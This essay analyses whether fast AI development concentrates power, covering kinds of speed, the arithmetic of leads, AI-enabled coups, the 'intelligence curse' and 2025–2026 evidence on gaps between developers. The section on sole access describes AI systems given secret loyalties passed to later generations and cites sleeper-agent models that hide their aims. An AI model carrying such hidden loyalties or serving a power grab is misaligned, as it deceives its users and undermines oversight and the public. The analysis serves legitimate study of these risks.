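# Whether fast AI development concentrates power, and whether that makes the long-term future easier to influence

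## The argument and the terms it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes that comparison and lists long-lived dictatorships and something close to utopia among the possible results. The result may depend on the transition period, which begins when AI can do most human research and economic work and ends when a new distribution of power has settled.

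One argument is that if AI develops quickly, courts, legislatures, rival firms and foreign governments will have little time to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, argues that the world would have to deal with a string of new problems much faster than its institutions normally work, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are available only if people prepare them beforehand. Meanwhile, the few companies, governments or individuals with the best systems would hold most of the power. The long-term effects of AI would then depend on a small number of decisions, so it would be easier for somebody to improve those effects than in a slow transition, where millions of people each make a small part of the decision.

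The argument has four premises:

1. Faster AI development concentrates power during the transition period.
2. The outcome then depends on few actors.
3. People who are trying to improve the future can move those actors in a foreseeably good direction.
4. What the actors decide lasts.

Therefore faster AI development makes the long-term future easier to influence for the better.

The conclusion needs all four. If speed does not concentrate power, a fast transition has as many hands on it as a slow one. If power does concentrate, but its holders are in a race that forces each to copy the others, then few people hold power and still nobody's choice settles much. A handful of rulers whom no well-meaning outsider can reach, or whom outsiders can reach but would push the wrong way, are no help either. And a good decision that the next government reverses buys a few good years. Someone who gives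 each premise a 70% chance, supposing the earlier ones to be true, should give all four together only about 24%. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

The argument also depends on a comparison between fast and slow transitions. Even if a few powerful people would listen to good advice, they must be easier to influence than whatever shapes a slow transition. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Vinding (2022) points out that formal institutions and widely held values can influence large numbers of decision-makers at once, so a world of dispersed power may offer its own ways to influence the future.

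Speed does not imply concentration by definition either. Vinding notes that fast growth could occur in a single system or in something like a whole economy of machines growing together, and he thinks the second is considerably more likely. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a takeover by one small team would require more than very smart machines arriving soon or a world economy growing much faster than today's. A team that starts out tiny would have to become better at improving its own AI than the rest of the world combined, including other AI teams, within hours to months. Hanson was asking whether society should worry now about AI escaping control, but his distinction between speed and concentration applies here too. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, separates them in its scenarios of advanced AI,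 with the speed of progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other.

### Three things called speed

"Faster AI development" can mean an earlier arrival date, which is when somebody first builds transformative AI. It can mean a faster takeoff, with less time between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. Or it can mean faster diffusion, the spread of AI through companies, governments and daily life after its invention.

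People often confuse these, partly because the vocabulary is misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that a "slow" takeoff is in one sense faster than a sudden one. If both reach the same level at the same time, AI is more capable along the way in the slow one, because useful AI arrives earlier. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose work the post reviews, therefore measures takeoff in calendar time, from when AI could do 20% of jobs to when it could do 100%. This period starts earlier than in the definition above, when AI is still well short of human level. "Could" means that the AI is capable enough in principle. Whether firms actually give it the jobs depends on how they adapt it to particular tasks, which is a matter of diffusion.

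Arrival can be early and takeoff quick while diffusion has hardly begun, as in the earliest scenario in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). There, AI takes over all of the research that improves AI by the end of 2027. An intelligence explosion follows, meaning rapid progress that comes from AI systems doing this research. Yet governments and most industries outside software have adopted little AI, and the world looks much as it did in early 2026. Slow diffusion is believable given the history of general purpose technologies, those with uses all over the economy. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that they usually transform societies very gradually and in a staggered way, because of frictions and barriers.

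The first premise, that "faster AI development concentrates power", is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone specifies which kind of speed they mean. An actor with a powerful system that nobody else has learned to use is in a very strong position. If the developer instead sold the system to every ministry, firm and household within months, it would lose much of that advantage, even if the arrival date and takeoff were unchanged. So quicker diffusion plausibly spreads power, at least where buyers get something close to the best version, while a quicker takeoff plausibly concentrates it.

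A related term is the lead, the time by which the top AI developer is ahead of a rival. A six-month lead is modest if AI improves only a little in six months, but it could be decisive if the whole takeoff happens within that time.

The three kinds of speed tend to go together. Forethought expects a later arrival to come with a slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and AI will probably automate the fastest of these feedback loops first. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to find, both the arrival and the takeoff will take longer. These are reasons to expect a correlation, but the arrival date isn't enough to infer how fast the takeoff will be.

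### What counts as concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a few people can make important decisions without others' consent. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that today. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

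Market share, wealth and formal office are evidence of power, but they are not the same as power. A company can sell nearly all of some product and still have to stop when a court orders it to. A LessWrong post that is also called *Extreme power concentration* follows the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. People can trade one kind for another, as when a businessman backs a politician, but the kinds are surprisingly independent. The post gives the example of a powerful FBI official, who may find it hard to become very rich or famous. Formal office is also limited, since a president depends on soldiers and officials to carry out orders.

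For the extreme case the most careful definition comes from Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Following Max Weber, they take power to be an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven power concentration then has three components, and a scenario must have all of them:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people believe.
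- The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Entrenchment is close to what other writers call lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, persists for a very long time. Stead and Hobbs give several routes to it. For instance, rulers might no longer need allies who could turn on them, or workers and soldiers might lose their bargaining power because they are no longer needed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds shaping AI systems' goals so attractive because these systems may preserve their goals better than humans do.

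The Stead and Hobbs definition of extreme power concentration includes entrenchment. If the four-premise argument uses this definition, its first premise, that speed produces extreme power concentration, already includes the claim that the result lasts. A critic who accepts the first premise has then accepted most of the fourth. The looser definition, under which a few people decide without the consent of others, leaves open how long they go on doing so.

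A firm that earns most of the world's AI revenue and obeys the law has acquired a great deal of economic power. But as long as a parliament can tax it and a regulator can break it up, most people have not lost their say, so this does not count as disempowerment. What matters is whether the firm could get away with refusing to be taxed or broken up. Stead and Hobbs describe an actor that controls AI infrastructure on which governments and industries depend, and that uses this position to dictate terms and resist regulation. Such a firm might never break a law either, because it helped write the laws, and for some years the two firms could look identical from outside.

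An elected government that alone controls advanced AI is harder to classify, though it has clearly gained power. At home, a few people can decide without consent only if the legislature, the voters, and the officers and civil servants who can refuse orders no longer constrain them. These safeguards depend partly on the government's need for human help, so AI that obeys the head of state directly would weaken them. Most of humanity, however, lives abroad and has no vote in that country. A government that used its monopoly to overrule foreigners would disempower most of the world's people even if its elections were fair. 80,000 Hours cautions that seizing control of one institution does not yet meet its definition of power concentration, because no institution today makes all the important decisions. A government with the world's only advanced AI would come closer to doing so than any existing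 government does.

Last, suppose that a hundred people control everything but must all agree before they act. No single member can impose a plan, but this makes little difference to the other eight billion people, who have no veto. Power has therefore concentrated by the loose definition, and by the strict one too if the hundred use their position to shut everyone else out for good. Forethought defines extreme concentration as fewer than 20 people controlling roughly all the world's resources, but one of the note's contributors still calls concentration in 100 people "intense".

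The size of a group is a poor guide to how easily an outsider can influence its decisions. Suppose a plan needs the agreement of all hundred members of a group, who decide independently, and an outsider has a 95% chance of persuading each one. The chance of persuading all of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. An outsider who only wants to block the plan needs to persuade just one member, and even with a 5% chance at each, has a better than 99% chance of succeeding. Members of real committees influence one another, so the true figures would be less lopsided. But a small group with many vetoes is still easy to block and very hard to steer towards a particular plan, so decision rules can matter as much as size.

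### Importance, tractability and leverage

An event is important if a great deal depends on how it turns out. Its tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort changes the outcome. Leverage combines the two into the expected long-term value of an effort, assuming a particular scenario comes about. Forethought leaves the scenario's probability out of leverage and multiplies it in afterwards when deciding where to spend money or time.

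A more important scenario can offer less leverage, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that in one scenario the good outcome is worth 100 units more than the bad one, and a year of one person's work raises the chance of the good outcome by 0.01 percentage points. That work is worth 0.01 units. In a second scenario the difference is only 10 units, but the same year of work raises the chance by a full percentage point, so it is worth 0.1 units. The second scenario is less important but offers ten times the leverage. Work aimed at the first scenario has the higher expected value if the second is less than a tenth as likely as the first.

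People who want to shape AI often reason that because it will change everything, it is where effort counts most. Garfinkel (2018) objects to this inference in a conference talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel changed nearly everything, yet he finds it hard to imagine what an individual early in their development could have done to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. For Garfinkel, leverage requires an outcome that is still open, that is likely to last once settled, and that people can foresee being good or bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* predicts a similar difficulty for technical work on AI that develops gradually, like an economy.

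An event can fail to meet that standard in several ways. Economic pressure may lead to much the same result whoever is in charge, so that the change is huge but no one could affect it much. The outcome may be far from settled, but nobody can tell which actions would improve it. Or some people may know what would help but have no access to those who decide.

Concentration bears on that last difficulty because it can raise importance while lowering tractability. 80,000 Hours remarks that if an enormous intelligence explosion gave one developer exclusive access to godlike AI, what happened next would arguably be up to that developer alone. Outsiders might have no leverage. The same profile rates the scale of the problem as potentially very large and says it is hard to tell how tractable prevention is, because so few people have tried.

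## How faster AI development could concentrate power

The case that speed concentrates power usually begins with AI that does AI research. If a developer's systems could do its researchers' jobs, its research staff would in effect suddenly become much larger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ now. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the 500,000 that an AI system uses on a research task of up to one working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

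These AI researchers would build better AI, which would do better research. Software would probably improve first, because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while chip factories take years to build. By the time a rival automates its own research a few months later, the leader may be much further ahead. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists this as one of the dangers of AI that improves AI, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

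### The arithmetic of leads

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how capability grows. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose two developers follow the same path, one L years ahead of the other. If capability grows exponentially at rate g, the leader's capability at time t is exp(gt) and the rival's is exp(g(t − L)). The leader's advantage, the ratio of their capabilities, is exp(gL), which stays constant as long as g and L do.

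Progress could also accelerate. A simple example is the curve 1/(T − t), which climbs towards infinity as the date T approaches. If the leader is L months ahead, its advantage is 1 + L/(T − t), which rises even though L does not.

| Growth of capability | Lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 6 months | 2 times |
| Sixteenfold a year | 6 months | 4 times |
| Sixteenfold a year | 3 months | 2 times |
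| 1/(T − t), two years before T | 6 months | 1.25 times |
| 1/(T − t), three months before T | 6 months | 3 times |
| 1/(T − t), one month before T | 6 months | 7 times |

Speed concentrates power through this mechanism only if leads do not shrink in proportion. Going from fourfold to sixteenfold growth doubles g, but if the lead also halves, the rival is no worse off. The same is true when growth accelerates. If the lead were always a quarter of the time left before T, it would be six months with two years left and about a week with one month left, but the advantage would stay at 1.25.

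Whether a lead shrinks depends on what keeps the rival behind. A rival that learns nothing from the leader and repeats the same work later stays the same number of months behind, however fast both go. A rival catches up if it can copy the leader's work, for instance by hiring the leader's staff, reading its publications or stealing its software. The leader can also extend its lead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects as ways to do this.

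William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply similar arithmetic to whole economies in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In their toy example, an economy's size at time t is exp(t²), and one group is one unit of time ahead of another. The leading group is about 20 times richer when the other is at t = 1 and about 150 times richer when the other is at t = 2, though both follow the same curve.

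If capability counts how many AI workers of a given quality a company can run, a leader with an advantage of 7 has seven times the staff, but not necessarily seven times the power. The extra staff might be decisive in a contest to find flaws in the other side's software and of little use in a court case.

### Whether progress would accelerate

A fixed lead becomes more valuable over time only if growth is faster than exponential. In economists' models of automated research, this depends on r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all of the research, better software means more research effort. If r is above 1, this feedback more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the growth rate rises. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential and a six-month lead is worth the same over time. If r is below 1, growth slows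 and the leader's advantage shrinks.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. If two developers are six months apart on this path, the leader's software would be about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's when the leader automates its research, and roughly 40 times as efficient 17 months later.

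The inputs behind that result are shaky. The 90% credible intervals for r are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have been due to more chips. Nobody knows whether experiments need ever more computing power as AI systems grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly calls accelerating software progress plausible and worth preparing for but the evidence inconclusive. In a survey it cites, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

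Ord gives a mathematical reason to doubt the steepest growth curves. He calls the time it takes to design, train and test each new system the generation time, and he proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough, for instance by halving every round. If the generation time never drops below some minimum, capability cannot follow a curve like 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at time T, no matter how much each new system improves on the last. Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, so a minimum is plausible.

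This makes the last rows of the table less realistic, but growth can still be faster than exponential when every generation takes equally long, and a fixed lead still becomes more valuable. If a generation takes three months, a developer six months ahead is two generations ahead, and each generation may be a bigger jump than the last.

Physical and computational limits would eventually end the acceleration, and a rival six months behind would reach them about six months after the leader. The leader's large advantage may therefore be short. A faster takeoff makes the leader stronger during those months but doesn't extend them, so the leader has to turn its advantage into something more durable before the rival catches up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to do this, such as securing rare minerals and sites for power stations before others see their importance, filing patents on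 an unprecedented scale, or shaping regulation. These are conjectures, and some depend on mining, construction or legislation, which can be slow.

The opposite case, that a slow takeoff leaves power dispersed, is older. In a note published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare takeoffs that last days, weeks or months with ones that last years or decades. They think a slow takeoff is more likely to lead to a world with many powerful actors, because commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems for different uses, and competitors would have time to bring alternatives up to the same standard. Both reasons are sensible, though the note has no data to support them. The second depends on the same condition on leads as before, that catching up takes a fairly fixed amount of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a world with many powers to preserve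 something close to the existing balance, but they do not think it is clear that this would be better overall.

### AI in place of soldiers, officials and workers

A chief executive gains little from leading every other AI developer if the police can still arrest them. To rule a country, someone needs other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run. AI workers could let a handful of people carry out projects that large without having to persuade anyone else that they were a good idea.

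*AI-Enabled Coups* applies this to the state and warns about AI systems with "singular loyalty", which obey one person or a small group above the law. A head of state might insist on such loyalty in military robots, arguing that he is commander-in-chief. Or engineers might train the robots to obey both the law and the commander without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

Davidson explained in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP why even partial automation could matter. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he said that soldiers in a coup do not want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have succeeded. A tenth of the army can be enough if the other nine tenths do nothing. Similarly, a plotter might need only a tenth of a country's military robots to be secretly loyal to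 them, provided that the rest default to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

After a coup, new rulers need the country to function. Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that governed so badly and became so unpopular that it handed power back. If the regime could have replaced everyone who would not cooperate, it would have had less reason to give up.

The argument's claims about coups in general draw on the historical record. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Its claims about AI rest on reasoning and invented scenarios, such as one in which the head of a government AI project surrounds the White House with robots. Forethought acknowledges that its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems that existed in April 2025, when the report came out.

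Armies are also slow to adopt new technology. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the coups report, accepted this on the 80,000 Hours podcast but did not find it reassuring, because an army that buys cautiously for years has little practice in vetting AI and might then buy in a hurry when a rival power starts to. She gave the Manhattan Project, which took four or five years, as an example of how fast a government can move under such pressure.

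Workers have power because governments depend on their taxes and employers need their labour. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments will stop serving their citizens once most public revenue comes from AI companies instead. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. Norway has avoided the resource curse despite its oil. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, in which case today's democracies might be protected too. Hadshar raised another possible explanation, that Norway relies less on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, against 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share of revenue is what matters, strong institutions would not protect the citizens of a state that gets nearly all of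 its revenue from AI.

Her interviewer objected that democracies already give the vote to retired and unemployed people, who pay for little of what the state does. It would also be very hard to take away rights that people spent decades winning. Hadshar did not expect the vote to disappear in a country like the United States. She was more worried that parties would choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that made them, and that elections would be decided by who offered the largest handouts while a few people settled foreign policy and investment. This scenario is speculative, but the objection applies less to it than to one in which somebody abolishes elections.

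This mechanism requires AI that can do the work and a state or economy that has adopted it, but not a fast takeoff. Quick diffusion can spread power or concentrate it. Selling good AI to every household probably spreads it, but filling an army or civil service with AI that obeys one person concentrates it, and the sooner that happens, the less time there is to write better rules. A gradual transition might strengthen some workers for a while. If office work is automated first, people who can do manual jobs become more valuable, and Hadshar hoped they could use that period to secure their political position.

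### Sole access to the strongest systems

A developer can be level with its closest competitor and still be far ahead of everyone else, because companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. When progress is steady, this delay leaves ministries, journalists and courts with models slightly older than the developer's own. During a rapid acceleration, the same delay could leave them with models several times weaker.

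Access could also narrow inside the company. Today many employees use the newest models because they need them to do their jobs. Forethought expects developers to restrict the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for good safety reasons, but senior executives or officials may be able to demand an exemption. It also expects that once AI does the research, human researchers will no longer need access and may lose their jobs. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of expert AI systems, and nobody else would know how capable they are.

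That person could also give the systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve their users while advancing his interests. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until governments and armies were using systems that had it. Hadshar argued that if one supplier were far ahead, a defence ministry would struggle to check its products, because the only AI capable enough to inspect them would come from the same supplier. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But the coups report acknowledged that the deception AI systems could learn at the time was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system without colleagues noticing.

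Several pressures towards fewer developers do not depend on takeoff speed. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. The cost of training frontier models was rising quickly, and the coups report quoted a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. High fixed costs and cheap copies are the usual conditions for a natural monopoly. A government might also merge the country's AI projects for security reasons, which could give the merged project a lead of many years. All of this could happen in a slow transition, which would give governments and markets more time to consolidate AI development.

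Some factors also work against the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours notes that if developers get more of their progress from letting models think for longer, and less from enormous training runs, more companies may be able to compete. Strong competition would give everyone access to better models. A would-be dictator who suspects that his AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals he intends, also has good reason not to rely on it for a coup.

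### Checks that work at human speed

Laws, elections and courts limit power only if they act in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their scenario, the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If politics sped up as much as technology, the outcome would be the same, but people still have to sleep, read and argue, and many institutions have fixed timetables. With technology moving ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years' worth of change. During the Covid pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it has to give 15 days' public notice.

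The weakening of checks on power is the mechanism that depends most directly on speed. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and the parts of a government can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far better than the rest at planning and acting. They fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. They also point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. An early takeoff could therefore weaken checks on power even if it were slow, because fewer safeguards would be in place when it began.

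Slow institutions can also delay people who are trying to gain power. An ambitious executive may need permits, factories, suppliers and military contracts, all of which depend on those institutions. A coup that uses the army's own robots cannot happen until the army has bought them. Chan and colleagues also mention that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, and that the spread of AI to other actors could help preserve checks on power. Governments can use AI too, though they would need to have adopted it in time.

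The paper has data on how far companies have automated AI research and on whether progress might accelerate, but it supports its claims about power with only about a paragraph of argument. An r of 1.5 would not by itself show that a state or company would escape its constraints.

### Concentration without a fast takeoff

In the profile and the interview, Hadshar distinguishes three routes to extreme concentration of power: power grabs, economic forces, and "epistemic interference", or people losing the ability to understand what is going on and act together. She expects these routes to combine. For example, a company that grows rich can buy political influence, and a confused public is less likely to object.

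Some versions of these routes do need a large intelligence explosion. In one, a company secretly builds a robot army before anybody can respond. In another, a country or company "outgrows the world" by growing so much faster than everyone else that it ends up with nearly all of the world's output. Both need one actor to get far ahead and stay there.

A head of state who fills the army with AI loyal to him personally doesn't need one company to be ahead of the others. Several equally good companies could supply the systems, and he could succeed if neither they nor the legislature stopped him. The intelligence curse would probably take effect late and gradually. Hadshar thinks that epistemic interference may matter more in slower transitions, since a very fast one leaves little time to gain power by shaping what people believe. Power could also become concentrated without a single winner, if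 the heads of several evenly matched companies made most of the important decisions between them.

She worried less about a world in which change continued at its present pace, because she thought institutions could then respond in time. But she did not find that world plausible, since she expected technology to move much faster than it does today, even without an intelligence explosion.

In its profile, 80,000 Hours describes its economic routes as quite speculative and epistemic interference as the least studied of the three, and reports that experts disagree about which matters most. It also lists reasons why power might stay dispersed, including weak feedback from automated research and the efforts of people who already have power to keep it. The profile, the coups report and the paper by Chan and colleagues mostly agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent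 teams, because Hadshar worked on the profile and the coups report, and Davidson worked on the coups report and the paper.

The argument about influence depends on how much more concentrated power would be after a fast transition than after a slow one. If, to use invented numbers, power became extremely concentrated in 30% of fast transitions and 20% of slow ones, speed would concentrate power, but two thirds of the risk in a fast transition would also exist in a slow one. None of the three works is an attempt to estimate this difference. The mechanisms suggest that a fast takeoff makes a single dominant developer or state more likely, especially if rivals cannot copy the leader, but they give much less reason to think that a slow takeoff would leave power with the public.

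## What the evidence so far shows about concentration

Power is unevenly distributed today, but nobody has most of it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market prices, and China about a sixth. When output is adjusted for price differences between countries, China has the largest share, at about a fifth. The largest companies by sales, Walmart and Amazon, each take in around $700 billion a year, which equals about 0.6% of world output. That figure overstates their share, because much of the money goes straight to suppliers.

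AI developers are far smaller. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. That is roughly 0.04% of world output.

Fast growth could change this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote, it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. A company of OpenAI's size that tripled its revenue every year would pass 1% of world output in about three years. But OpenAI's revenue had barely moved in the two months before the November report, so such growth may not continue.

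### Chips, computing power, models and users

AI is much more concentrated than the economy as a whole, though the degree varies across the industry. Chips are probably the most concentrated part. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI developers use. None of them is a leading AI developer, and all three need governments' permission to export. The United States has used this to restrict sales to China, but some chips still get through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

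Computing capacity belongs mostly to a handful of very large cloud companies. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, the owners of data centres have some choice about whom to serve. Much of the money is American. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, as Caixin Global reported in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

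Only three companies are in contention for the most capable AI model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). As of April 2025, the same three companies were the only ones ever to have held the top score on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. On these measures, eighteen months of rapid progress neither left one company in the lead nor added a fourth contender.

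AI use is much more widely spread than AI supply. Only 3% of American firms were adopting AI in the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). Newer Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at about a quarter by December 2026, though the two surveys may not count adoption in the same way.

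However, a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts as an adopter, and AI developers use AI far more intensively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. Few organisations outside the industry could pay that for each member of staff, although OpenAI presumably spends less than the list price to run the agents.

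### How far ahead the leaders are

American developers have a short lead over Chinese developers. Every model at the frontier of the Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Its data for this comparison run to December 2025. Caixin Global's report of "near parity" uses a different measure, a 2.7% difference in performance between the two countries' best models. The two findings are compatible, because two models can be months apart and still get almost the same score on a test when both answer almost every question correctly.

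A second gap separates closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models around three months behind in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

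Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
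| Open-weight behind closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, possibly because developers can train for a test whose questions they have seen. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1.

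The first premise depends on whether leads shrink as progress speeds up, and progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out in September 2024, compared with six points a year for other models. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded from Anthropic's internal data that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

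The open-weight lag grew slightly, from three months to four, while the speed of development doubled. If leads shrank in proportion to speed, the lag would have fallen to six weeks. This modestly supports the first premise, because it suggests that followers need a fairly fixed amount of time to catch up, and that the leaders' advantage in capability has therefore grown. The extra month deserves little weight, though, because both lags are averages over short periods, new models arrive in jumps, and METR's estimate covers one company and includes models the company had not released.

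The top three developers are close enough together that none could soon outgrow the other two. All three are months ahead of the models the public can run for itself, and their unreleased models put them further ahead. So far the evidence fits a small group pulling slightly away from everyone else better than it fits one company pulling away from the group.

### What helps followers catch up

Developers that are behind can learn from a leader's products. In distillation, a developer has a strong model answer many questions and then trains its own model on the answers, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. How much it helped them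 is unclear. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation only works on models that the follower can query, so a leader that sells access to its best model also lets rivals learn from it. If automated research made it more profitable to use a model internally than to sell access, leaders could keep their best models in-house, and the lag could grow when it mattered most. Nobody has tested this, because the leading developers still earn their money by selling access.

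Falling costs also help followers. Stewart describes an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

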